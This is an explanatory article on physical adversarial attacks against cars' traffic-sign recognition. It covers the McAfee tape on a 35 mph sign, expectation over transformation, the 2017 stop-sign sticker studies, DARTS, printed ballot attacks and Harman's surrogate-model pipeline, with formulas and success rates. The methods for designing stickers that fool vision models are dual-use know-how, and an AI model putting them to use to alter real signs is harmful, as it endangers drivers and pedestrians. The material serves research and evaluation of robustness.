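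Human drivers have much less trouble than cameras with electronic signs. The lights in many of these signs switch on and off too fast for people to see, but a camera with a short exposure can catch part of the number while it is dark. In 2019 the toll-road company Transurban reported on seven commercial cars driven over 5,500 km of Queensland motorway. According to iMOVE Australia's summary, the cars misread or could not read electronic speed signs 65% of the time on open roads and 95% in a tunnel. The Austroads audit also found very low detection rates for these signs, and the Tesla in Thatcham's test struggled with them seven years later. Even without an attacker, a flickering sign can cause an error that no human driver would make, which is often taken as a mark of an adversarial example.

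### Misleading surroundings

Sometimes the camera reads a number correctly but from the wrong object, even though nothing is wrong with the sign or the picture. *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů*, an article from the Czech motoring publication Auto.cz, describes early systems that read stickers on trailers, advertisements on billboards and signs meant for other roads or for the entrances to business sites. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of pedestrians wearing T-shirts printed with road signs, and report finding many such shirts for sale.

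Much as in an appearing attack, the car shows the driver a speed limit that does not apply to the road, and may keep showing it. OKdiario's *Why does the speed limit recognition in your car keep getting it* describes a Citroën C5 Aircross that kept showing 5 mph for more than three miles after it left a car park. This is a single anecdote, but Thatcham's testers also saw readings of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph several times, none of which is a legal road limit in the UK. At least some of those readings could have come from signs on private land.

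Clutter was the main weakness of the software in the ZOE1 study. On the larger city roads, for every 100 real signs it made about 120 detections that were false or in the wrong category. It also confused traffic lights with railway signals and the light displays at service stations. Surroundings can also make a detector miss objects. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving one object around the background of a picture occasionally caused the detector to miss or mislabel others.

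A wrong speed limit on the dashboard may not come from the camera. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's FSD, which does most of the driving while a person supervises, over three days and about 400 km. The screen showed that the system had recognised 30 km/h signs, yet it often gave the limit as 50. On most of the 30 km/h stretches around Brussels the car drove too fast, averaging 44 km/h, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The test was small and the group has a cause to promote. Tesla did not comment, but it had published a study saying that its cars do not speed excessively. Still, the screen showed both numbers, so the fault arose after the camera had read the sign, although the article's headline says "misreads".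 A tester who looked only at the displayed limit could easily have blamed tape like that on McAfee's sign if it had been on one of these roads.

### Graffiti and damage aimed at a machine

Most people who spray graffiti on road signs mean it for other people. It adds strong dark edges wherever there was room, and it may cover the number. In Zagreb, no car correctly read a sign with graffiti over its symbols, and nearly all displayed nothing. Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě* quotes a road-safety expert who blames bent, scribbled-on and covered signs for cars' mistakes, and points out that damaged signs are a problem for people too.

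Most of the cars' wrong readings came from small alterations. With the first version of the small changes, 27% of all readings were wrong, compared with 5% for untouched signs and at most 2% for graffiti. The camera still recognizes a lightly altered sign as a sign, but not a heavily damaged one. An attacker who wants one particular wrong number therefore has a reason besides concealment to use little material.

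The 27% may include some readings that a person would also have made. The researchers chose speed limits that are easy to change into other limits, and in one case they placed black paper so that a 60 looked similar to an 80. They counted 80 as a wrong reading but did not ask any people to read the sign. They also worked out where to put the paper by eye, without computing its position from a model. The test shows that such changes could make cars on sale in 2020 read a wrong number.

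A study of designed damage should include a control with the same amount of tape placed at random on the same sign. If random tape causes the error just as often, the design adds nothing and the camera is bad at reading taped signs in general. McAfee placed its tape to fool a machine, but a strip of the same size that somebody stuck in the same place for fun would have produced the same image. Some researchers make computed patterns look like graffiti or sun damage, so an inspector can't infer the cause from the sign's appearance.

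### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose that a sticker of a certain size, placed at random on a speed sign, makes a model misread the sign 1% of the time. Vandals who put such stickers on 1,000 signs will cause about 10 misreadings, and won't know which signs they are. Now suppose that someone has a copy of the model and tries random placements on a picture of one sign until one works. The chance that 300 tries in a row all fail is

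0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so this person finds a working placement with a probability of about 95%. If the same placement also works on the other signs, 1,000 stickers could cause 1,000 misreadings where the vandals caused 10. This leaves out the difficult parts, which are obtaining a faithful copy of the model and making the sticker work outdoors, but the model itself is equally good in both cases.

The vandals' result depends on the average error, which weights each condition by how often it occurs:

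average error = sum over all conditions of (how often the condition occurs × how often the model errs in it)

The result of a thorough attacker depends on the worst-case error over a set of allowed changes, such as every possible placement of one sticker:

worst-case error = share of signs for which at least one allowed change causes an error

The small-change rule from the previous section is a special case. The usual score for a defence combines the two quantities by averaging the worst case over many pictures.

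A low average error does not guarantee a low worst-case error. These three invented models show how far apart the two can be.

| Model | How it fails | Average error with random stickers | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% of placements fool it, on every sign | 1% | 100% |
| B | Every placement fools it on 1% of signs, and none on the rest | 1% | 1% |
| C | Half of all placements fool it on 4% of signs, and none on the rest | 2% | 4% |

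Models A and B resist vandalism equally well, but a patient attacker can make A misread any sign and B only 1% of signs. Model C is worse than A against vandals but much better against the attacker. The calculation with 300 tries assumes a model like A, since further tries on the same sign would not help against B.

More ordinary testing gives only limited protection against an attacker. If a manufacturer tries 1,000 random stickers and sees no error, it can be about 95% confident that the average error is below 0.3%. But if a model has an error of 0.3% on every sign, an attacker has a 95% chance of success after about 1,000 random tries, roughly as many as the manufacturer made, and needs far fewer if they can use a gradient to choose where to look. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across handwritten digits and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. If every digit was equally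 easy to spoil, that corresponds to a success rate of about 11% per try.

A low worst-case error limits the average error for the same set of changes, because a model that no sticker can fool is safe from random stickers. It does not limit the error from changes outside that set, such as fog or leaves over half the sign. Gilmer and colleagues argue that it does not seem obviously desirable for a stop-sign classifier to tolerate tiny changes better if it reads ordinary signs worse.

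Even an average can mislead, because it depends on what is being averaged over. Since July 2024 the European Union has required every new car to have intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current speed limit and warns about speeding. To be approved, a system must show the right limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test of about 250 miles. Thatcham compared this score with the share of speed-limit changes at which each car displayed the new limit correctly.

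| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The first column gives a long stretch of road with one limit far more weight than a short village street, while the second weights them equally. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds in displaying the limit. All three cars pass the EU's threshold by distance, but only the BMW would pass a 90% threshold by change of limit.

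Neither column shows the size of the errors. The BMW was right more often, but Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that its errors were much larger than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph. The size of an error matters at least as much as its frequency when the concern is a 35 mph sign being read as 85.

The Zagreb test also shows the problem of weights. The cars read 21% of the signs correctly across all nine conditions, but a third of those conditions involved half-covered signs, which are much rarer than that on roads. The 21% therefore depends as much on the researchers' choice of conditions as on the cars. It isn't a worst-case figure either, because the researchers tried only a few alterations and did not search for the most damaging one.

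### Could the taped sign fool a person?

Mobileye, whose camera misread McAfee's taped sign, does not count tricking the camera as an attack. A spokesperson suggested to MIT Technology Review that the altered sign would fool even a human into reading 85. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal, the company said that such a change can also fool human drivers, and that the system was designed to assist a driver. McAfee's post says that many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it, and MIT Technology Review wrote that a passing driver would almost never notice.

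McAfee's claim is about whether people notice the tape, and Mobileye's is about which number they read, so both can be true. A driver who took the sign for an ordinary 85 would support both claims. One who noticed nothing and read 35 would support McAfee's but contradict Mobileye's. Neither company published a test with human readers.

Researchers could run such a test cheaply by showing people short video clips of the approach to a sign, at the speed and distance of a real drive, and asking for the number before mentioning any alteration. The clips should include untouched 35 signs, genuine 85 signs, the altered sign, and 35 signs with the same amount of tape in random places. Afterwards they would ask whether anything had looked odd. With 100 people, the estimated share who read the altered sign as 85 would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points, enough to tell a rare mistake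 from a common one.

If nearly everyone read the sign as 35, Mobileye's defence would be factually wrong, and the error would be the machine's. If most people read 85, the sign would be ambiguous, and it would be hard to blame the camera for reading it the same way. It is quite possible that people would read 35 from close up and 85 from further away, in which case the distance at which the camera read the sign would matter.

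Testing whether people also misread the sign would not settle whether the tape was an attack, because an input can be an adversarial example whether or not it also deceives people. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people fall for camouflage and disguises, and that changes computed to fool a model may also fool people who have little time to look. The test also would not settle whether the car behaved acceptably. A driver who reads 85 on a suburban street would probably doubt the sign, because the road, the houses and the other traffic all suggest a lower speed. Mobileye partly concedes this when it says that autonomous vehicles will use other sources, such as maps, in addition to sensing.

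### Safety standards and security standards

Car engineers treat accidents and attacks as separate disciplines, with separate standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns cases where every part works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. ISO 26262 covers broken parts. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers must look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or a faded sign, estimate the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver, but it excludes cybersecurity threats.

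Deliberate attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Under this standard, engineers list what an attacker could damage, rate how feasible and harmful each attack would be, and decide how to respond. UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, makes comparable work a legal condition for selling cars where it applies. Before authorities approve a type of vehicle, they check that its manufacturer has a system for managing cyber risk. The European Union has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024.

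A taped sign fits neither security nor safety engineering well. The tape was applied on purpose, which suggests security, but UN Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components, and the person applying the tape never touches them. A security team could reasonably conclude that nobody has broken into anything, while a safety team could set the case aside because it involves deliberate deception. If Mobileye is right that the tape is not an attack, it is a triggering condition like dirt or graffiti, and the manufacturer still has to deal with it.

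The estimated risk also depends on whether researchers treat the problem as one of safety or security. Safety analysts estimate how often a condition occurs, which leads to something like the average error. Nobody had documented a sign taped to fool a car outside research, so they would put the risk close to zero. Security analysts estimate how hard the attack would be for someone who tried, which is closer to the worst-case error. For the invented sticker, safety analysts would start from 1% and security analysts from 95%. Graffiti is harder to classify, because vandals act on purpose but place their marks more or less at random relative to what would fool the camera. The average error is therefore the right measure for graffiti, and safety analysts can use it once someone has measured how common graffiti is.

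Nobody has set common rules for how readable signs must be to machines, either. In 2013 the road-safety bodies EuroRAP and Euro NCAP warned that poor maintenance and inconsistent signs and markings had become a major obstacle to vehicle technology (Euro NCAP, *Cars of the future need "Readable" roads now*). In *Study on common specifications for road markings and road signs*, Babic, Babic and colleagues (2023) advised the European Commission that signs good enough for people are generally good enough for cars up to SAE Level 2, at which the car may steer and control its speed but the driver must watch the road at all times. This advice relies on the driver to catch the car's mistakes. More highly automated cars would need changes to maintenance, regulation and, to some extent, road design. The Commission's expert group on common specifications decided to cover only road markings, because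 too little was known about how signs affect driver assistance systems.

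## How an altered object keeps its effect when a camera sees it

The sticker calculation in the previous section left out the difficulty of making a sticker work outdoors. A computed change starts as numbers in an image file. Printing it, attaching it to an object, and photographing the object from wherever the car is each alter those numbers.

### What happens between the file and the model

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen shows, and they get others slightly wrong. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) found large colour errors in commercial 3D printing, which varied from one print to the next. A printed sign also reflects light differently from a real one. In a driving test reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), the car had to get closer to a printed stop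 sign than to a real one before its software detected it, even when the print was unaltered.

The camera records less detail as the car gets further away, because each pixel covers a larger patch of the sign and records roughly the average of that patch. Suppose the change is a fine chequerboard that brightens one pixel by 0.1 and darkens the next by the same amount. From twice as far away, each pixel covers four of the old ones, two brighter and two darker, so the change averages out to zero. A solid patch that is brighter by 0.1 stays brighter by 0.1 and only takes up fewer pixels.

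A camera at an angle to the sign sees the sign and its pattern squeezed in one direction. Sun and shade raise or lower all the pixel values, and glare can wash out both the pattern and the sign's number.

The last losses happen in software, when the system crops the image to the detector's box and resizes it for the classifier, in some well-known sign studies to only 32 by 32 pixels. If the box is slightly too far to the left, the whole pattern lands on different pixels from the ones the attacker planned for. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio avoided most of these losses in their 2016 experiment, in which they photographed altered prints with a phone. According to Athalye and colleagues, printed guide marks let the software straighten each photograph, crop it and resize it to match the original. The experiment therefore tested the effects of printing and camera noise, but hardly those of distance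 or angle.

### Averaging over many views

Expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that Athalye and colleagues introduced, deals with these losses by simulating them while it computes the change. An ordinary attack looks for the change that works best on one picture. EOT looks for the change with the best average result over many views of the object:

min over d of the average, over t drawn from T, of [ loss(f(t(x + d)), y\*) + λ × distance(t(x + d), t(x)) ]

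As before, x is the original picture, d is the change and f is the model. Each t is one transformation, such as a combination of rotation, distance and lighting, and T is the distribution of transformations the attacker wants the change to withstand. The label y\* is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives y\*, so it is small when that probability is high. The distance term measures how different the altered and original objects look in the same view, and λ sets how much weight goes to keeping that difference small.

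The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows why the average matters. Its weights are the same, but the picture now has pixel values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1 and considers three views. The near view leaves the picture unchanged. In the far view, blurring replaces pixels 1 and 2 with their average, and pixels 3 and 4 with theirs. In the shifted view, the box moves one pixel to the left, so it includes a background pixel of 0.45 and loses pixel 4.

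A fine change darkens pixels 1 and 3 and brightens pixels 2 and 4. A coarse change darkens pixels 1 and 2 and brightens pixels 3 and 4. The table shows which label scores highest and by how much.

| View | Untouched | Fine change | Coarse change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | "35" by 0.1 | **"85" by 0.5** | **"85" by 0.1** |
| Far | "35" by 0.1 | "35" by 0.1 | **"85" by 0.1** |
| Shifted | "35" by 0.1 | "35" by 0.5 | **"85" by 0.1** |
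| Average loss for "85" | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The fine change is the best possible one for the near view, where its loss is 0.47, compared with 0.64 for the coarse change. But it has no effect in the far view and works against the attacker in the shifted one, so on average it is barely better than no change. The coarse change works in all three views. EOT finds it by adding up each pixel's influence over those views. The sums are 1.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −2.5, where positive values favour "35", so the attacker darkens the first two pixels and brightens the last two.

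The coarse change is also a weaker attack. If "35" had led by 0.3 in each view, the coarse pattern would have failed in all of them, and the attacker would have had to change every pixel by more than 0.15. Athalye and colleagues found that real pictures also generally need a larger change when the range of views is wider. For some ranges an attack is impossible; for example, no change can withstand a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

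An attacker can't list every possible view, so the method samples a new batch of views at each step, computes the gradient for each one, and adjusts the alteration using the average gradient. The method also works for solid objects. Once the rendering software has fixed the object's position and the lighting, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of colors on the object's surface, so the gradient with respect to those colors is easy to compute.

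Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on a publicly available classifier of everyday objects whose internals they fully knew. They altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a randomly chosen wrong label, and on average the classifier gave that label in 96.4% of random simulated views. For 200 simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for some. They then had two objects, a turtle and a baseball, 3D-printed and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. Many of the remaining labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle.

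Two objects are a small sample, and the views covered a narrow range of distances. In the simulation used to design the objects, the furthest camera position was only 20% further away than the nearest. If a car's camera reads a sign at distances from 40 feet down to 5 feet, the furthest distance is eight times the nearest.

### Keeping the change on the sign and in printable colours

An attacker can repaint a turtle all over but can't repaint the trees behind a road sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore multiplied the change by a mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the attacker may alter the picture and a 0 everywhere else. Their method minimises the sum of three terms:

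λ × size(M·d) + NPS + average over i of loss(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)), y\*)

M is the mask, and the first term keeps the masked change small. Each xᵢ is a different picture of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and stretches the change to fit the sign in that picture, as a real sticker would turn with the sign. Some pictures are photographs taken at various distances and angles, and others are copies edited to change the brightness or cropping. Photographs capture effects that nobody thought to simulate, but, as Athalye and colleagues point out, somebody has to take and prepare many photographs for every object.

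NPS is the non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues took from earlier work on spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. For each colour in the change, it multiplies the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can make, then adds up the products. Suppose a printer can make only three greys, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A grey of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0 × 0.3 = 0, because it matches one exactly. A grey of 0.6 scores 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008, and pure white scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. The penalty steers the search towards colours the printer can reproduce accurately. Athalye and colleagues instead treated colour errors as another random transformation, which suits a printer whose errors differ from print to print.

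Masks also affect what people see. Eykholt and colleagues shaped theirs like graffiti, which drivers expect and ignore. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) changed only the red part of a stop sign, not the white letters, because limiting the overall size of the change had produced signs that people found hard to recognise.

### The dispute of 2017

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that physical attacks were not a major concern for self-driving cars, because a car approaching a stop sign sees it from many distances and angles. If an alteration to the sign works only at some of them, the car will misread a few frames, and a majority vote over all the frames will correct the error.

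Researchers altered 100 cropped pictures of stop signs with three standard attacks against the detector YOLO, printed them on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The most effective attack at close range was an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered this way and 65% of the untouched prints. At 1.5 metres, the attack made almost no difference, with YOLO detecting 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the untouched ones. The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs, though it once labelled one a sports ball in two frames.

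These results support a weaker claim than the paper's title. YOLO missed 72% of the untouched prints at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. Distance also did not always weaken the attack. When signs were altered with the basic fast gradient sign method to fool a classifier, the detection rate was 70% of the rate for untouched prints at 0.5 metres and 23% at 1.5 metres, probably because that pattern was coarser. Most importantly, the researchers had computed each change for a single picture. They asked in the same paper whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions.

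Athalye and colleagues made a picture of a cat that a classifier misread at many sizes and angles, and later made the turtle and the baseball. Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs. They trained two sign classifiers, one on American signs and one mostly on German signs, and used full knowledge of both to compute the alterations. For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the driving tests, they started recording about 250 feet away, drove at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier read the sign as the speed limit the researchers had chosen in advance.

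| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers like written graffiti | American | 67% | – |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Similar abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier correctly read an untouched sign from the same position, so ordinary errors could not inflate the figures. But the researchers cropped every picture by hand. When they later cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in the frame, the abstract stickers made the American classifier read the sign as the intended speed limit 70% of the time, and the German one 60%. The classifiers still misread the sign in at least 90% of cases.

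In October, Lu and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on pictures and videos that Eykholt and colleagues had shared with them. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues argued that close, accurate cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle before classification. Detectors draw less exact boxes and may use the surroundings, so a pattern has to work in many positions within the box. Since no car receives neatly cropped pictures of signs, they saw no particular threat in an attack on a classifier alone.

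The reply by Lu and colleagues correctly limited what the stickers had proved, but it tested whether stickers designed for some models would fool another. Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for two small classifiers, so the stickers' failure against YOLO didn't show that ones designed for YOLO would also fail. Lu and colleagues accepted this and claimed only that there was no evidence yet of a physical object that could fool a detector.

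### Attacks designed for detectors

Two months later, members of the same team supplied some evidence in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They computed three stop-sign patterns from videos of approaches to real signs, using full knowledge of the Faster R-CNN detector. They tested the patterns first as edits to video and then as prints stuck to a real sign, with a smaller untouched sign nearby. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector found a stop sign.

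| Pattern | Edited into video | Printed | Untouched sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 65% | 58% |
| Second | 9% | 43% | 48% |
| Third, much more extreme | 3% | 37% | 74% |

All three patterns worked almost perfectly on video, but only the third clearly worked when printed. It was most effective in front of a dark tree, where the sign had little contrast with its background. When the sign was against the sky, the detector found it in 48 of 51 close-up frames, which matter most for a car that still has time to stop. Attempts to confine the change to a small area, as a sticker would, mostly failed.

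Chen and colleagues got much further in 2018 by adapting EOT to Faster R-CNN. This detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one sign, and it still detects the sign if even one box gets the right label, so they averaged the loss over all the boxes as well as over the views. The detector also discards surplus boxes in a step that has no usable gradient. In each round, the researchers ran that step, held the remaining boxes fixed and attacked their labels.

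Researchers tested three strongly altered stop signs in a car park, each beside a real one, and filmed them from a car approaching at 5 to 15 mph. The detector found the real sign in every frame. In 405 frames of the first altered sign, it detected a stop sign once, a person 190 times and nothing in the rest. It never recognised the other two as stop signs, in 445 and 367 frames. A majority vote over frames, which Lu and colleagues had relied on, would not have corrected these errors.

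The changes were obvious, and Chen and colleagues thought people would probably notice them but still recognise a stop sign. Versions with weaker changes did much worse in the indoor tests, where the detector reported the intended object from only 13% or 27% of positions. The signs also worked poorly against most other detectors. One of the three signs had made Faster R-CNN miss it throughout the drive, but six of seven other models recognised it as a stop sign from all 15 indoor positions.

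The exchange settled that a printed object can keep its effect on a classifier over a wide range of views if the attacker knows the model and the system supplies a reasonable crop. Chen and colleagues showed that such objects also exist for detectors, but only with conspicuous changes and full knowledge of the model. It remained open whether an inconspicuous sign could fool a detector, or whether any sign could fool one that the attacker had never seen. Chen and colleagues also noted that real products probably don't use a general-purpose detector like theirs, which had also learned to recognise sports balls.

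### Starting from something other than a road sign

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, replaced hand-cropping with software that searches each video frame for circles, cuts them out and passes them to a sign classifier. This partly addresses the objection about cropping, because nobody chooses where to crop. But the software finds circles by their edges, so recolouring the inside of a sign barely affects detection, and the attack still only had to fool the classifier.

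The starting picture in DARTS can be a road sign, a company logo or a blank disc. The researchers mask off the background, shrink the picture to the classifier's input size and compute a change over random variations in perspective, brightness and size. They then enlarge the change and add it to the original picture. The usual rule only limits how large the change can be. The researchers also needed a lower limit, so their objective stops rewarding reductions below a certain size, since a very small change may disappear in printing and filming.

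Ordinary logos also confuse a sign classifier, but its answers change with the view and usually have low confidence, so a system can ignore them. After a logo was altered in what is called an appearing attack, the answers became steady and confident, as they are for a real sign.

Sitawarin and colleagues altered seven logos to make a classifier mistake each one for each of 20 target signs. The classifier gave the intended answer for 85.71% of the altered images, but for only 65.07% of copies with random changes of view. In drive-by tests, the team reports success rates above 90%. Real roads were probably no easier than the simulation. The researchers used the digital tests to pick promising examples before printing any, so the drive-by figure describes the best candidates rather than all of them. Other teams choose which signs to test by showing candidates to a camera on a display, and any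 success rate measured after such a selection needs the same caution.

Some designs make use of the camera's position. Sitawarin and colleagues also made signs with lenticular printing, which is used for postcards whose picture changes when tilted. A driver and a camera at different angles can see two different signs, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with dots that goes on the camera itself. The dots stay in the same place in every frame, however the car moves, but the attacker needs physical access to the camera.

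### Printed ballots in 2026

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much larger comparison of digital and printed attacks. The researchers printed and scanned 144,000 altered pictures of the bubbles that American voters fill in on paper ballots. They trained four models to tell filled bubbles from blank ones. The models ranged from a linear classifier with 2,001 adjustable numbers to CaiT, a transformer with about 57 million. None of the four is used in elections.

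The team attacked each model in six ways, which differed mainly in how they limited the size of the change. The three most important limits here were on the largest change to any pixel, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the sum of all the changes. Six election security experts looked at printed examples to decide how strong each attack could be before people would notice it. The table shows the share of altered bubbles that each model still read correctly before and after printing and scanning.

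| Model | Limit on largest change | Limit on straight-line distance | Limit on sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50% → 58% | 50% → 55% | 50% → 60% |
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 95% | 50% → 71% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 99% | 0% → 97% |
| CaiT | 50% → 54% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |

Half of the bubbles were blank and half were filled, so a score of 50% often means that the model misread every bubble of one kind and none of the other. That could be enough to change a count.

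The attacks with the first two limits fooled VGG-16 every time when it read them as digital files. Once printed, one had no effect and the other had very little, while the attack that had been weaker as a file was the strongest. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the attack that limits the sum of changes works best in print for three of the four models. Most of the evidence for this ranking comes from VGG-16. On CaiT, the two best attacks differed by two bubbles in a thousand, and on ResNet-20, no printed attack did much more damage than ordinary printing errors.

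The gap is strikingly large, given that a scanner keeps distance, angle and light almost constant. A perfect attack became useless after printing, scanning and realignment, at least for two of the models. The researchers also passed every scan through a network trained to remove printing noise, which may have removed part of the attack as well. The study doesn't separate the network's effect from that of the other steps.

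The researchers also checked whether an attack works better on paper when the printed pattern is closer to the digital file, and found no such relation. This was a weak test, though, because one of the patterns that printed most faithfully changed only a single pixel and had hardly fooled most of the models even as a file.

The choice of attack can therefore decide the result of a physical study. According to Kamal and colleagues, Mahmood and colleagues had already fooled ballot classifiers with printed changes in a 2025 study, but they used only attacks that limit how much any one pixel can change. In the 2026 tests, using only those attacks would have made VGG-16 appear completely safe in print, although another attack made it misread 29% of the printed bubbles.

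## How a study moves from a laboratory model to a real car

Researchers who want to fool the closed camera of a production car usually design the alteration on a surrogate and hope that it also works on the car. Two early studies used this method and went on to test real cars. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), four researchers at Harman, which makes electronics for carmakers, computed patterns for whole signs and tried hundreds of them. A team at McAfee started with a few stickers and ended with one strip of tape. It finished its 18 months of work in 2019 and published the results in February 2020.

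### The model in the laboratory

McAfee's researchers began by reproducing published attacks. Their post links to the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method and to Eykholt and colleagues' work on stop signs with stickers. They built a sign classifier that used images from a high-resolution webcam. They first attacked it with digital changes, which made it give wrong answers with close to 100% confidence. Then they made stickers that imitated those changes. The stickers caused the classifier to mistake a stop sign for an "Added Lane" sign, which warns American drivers that another lane is joining the road.

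The attack would prove little if the classifier misread every sign with a sticker on it. The researchers also covered parts of the sign and put the stickers in random places, and the classifier still read the sign correctly. The position of the stickers therefore mattered, at least for this model. The post shows the check in a video but doesn't say how many placements the team tried.

They then switched to speed limit signs, because cars of the time did not brake for stop signs, but some used Mobileye's camera to display the speed limit. The webcam classifier correctly classified an untouched 35 mph sign with 95.93% confidence, and stickers changed its output to 45 mph. The same alteration made Inception-V3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, three well-known image classifiers, misclassify the sign. This is evidence that the attack transfers between research models, whose designs are public, but weaker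 evidence that it would transfer to a camera whose design is not.

The Harman team trained two surrogates of the same design on a public collection of German signs. They kept only the eight types of speed-limit sign, because most commercial systems recognised no other signs. One surrogate took pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and classified 98% of the test pictures correctly. The other took pictures of 128 by 128 pixels and classified 98.5% correctly. To check whether an attack transferred, the team tried it on a third classifier, which had a different design and an accuracy of 99.6% and was not used to compute the attacks.

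The Harman team computed the patterns by adapting DARTS, a method from Sitawarin and colleagues. DARTS fixes its set of simulated views at the start, but the team drew new random ones at every step, so a long run covered tens of thousands of views without slowing any step. They also changed the simulated lighting. DARTS adds the same amount to every pixel, which turns black digits grey. Real light works more like multiplication, so halving it takes a white area from 0.8 to 0.4 but a black digit only from 0.1 to 0.05.

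The Harman team's other change was to add a heavy penalty for any difference between a pixel's red, green and blue values, which in practice kept the patterns to shades of grey. A speed sign is mostly black digits on white, so a coloured blotch looks out of place even if it is a small change by the usual measures. Lowering only the green value of a white pixel by 0.3 makes it pink, and the straight-line distance from the original white is 0.3. Lowering all three values by 0.2 makes it light grey, and the distance is about 0.35. A method that only minimises distance would therefore make the pixel pink. The team thought the grey patterns could pass for natural wear or sun damage, but they did not test this on drivers.

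### Choosing which signs to print

Before starting, the Harman team guessed that fewer than 5% of their attacks would transfer to the car. At that rate, they would have had to print at least 20 full-size signs for each one that worked. They couldn't test images on the car's system indoors, because it read signs only while the car was moving. Instead, they displayed the altered signs on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 15 degrees vertically. At each position, they also photographed the clean version of the sign. They then ran both photographs through a different classifier from the one used to design the attack.

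They scored each sign by its physical adversarial success rate:

physical success rate = (views in which the model reads the clean sign correctly and the altered sign wrongly) / (views in which the model reads the clean sign correctly)

Suppose a team photographs a sign from 28 positions and the classifier reads the clean version correctly from 25 of them. If it misreads the altered version from 24 of those 25, the rate is 24/25 = 0.96. The other three positions don't count, regardless of how the classifier read the altered sign there.

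A less accurate classifier makes it clearer why the success rate leaves out positions where the clean sign is misread. Suppose the classifier reads the clean sign correctly from only 10 of the 28 positions, and misreads the altered sign from 9 of those 10 and from all 18 others. A plain count would credit the attack with 27 errors out of 28, or 96%, but the classifier misreads the clean sign from 18 of those positions too. The physical success rate counts only the 10 positions where the classifier reads the clean sign correctly, so it is 9/10, or 90%. Eykholt and colleagues had used a similar rule for their stop signs.

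The rate counts any wrong answer as a success, even though the Harman team designed each sign to produce one particular speed. It can also be based on very few views. A sign that the model reads correctly from two positions when clean, and misreads from both when altered, gets a perfect score of 1.0. Researchers should therefore report the number of views that counted next to the score.

Each altered image took one to four minutes to compute, so the roughly 1,500 candidates needed 25 to 100 hours of computing. About 100 of them scored above 0.9, meaning at least 23 errors in 25 countable views. The team narrowed these to a few dozen and picked the final set by hand, looking for high scores and patterns that ranged from faint to obvious. No single group of settings produced the best signs.

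Some of the high scores were probably due to luck. When a team picks the best of 1,500 candidates, those that scored well by chance tend to do worse in the next test. An attack is also more likely to work on a television than on a printed sign, because a television adds no printing errors and gives off its own light. Screening candidates on a television can save money, but a road test is still necessary.

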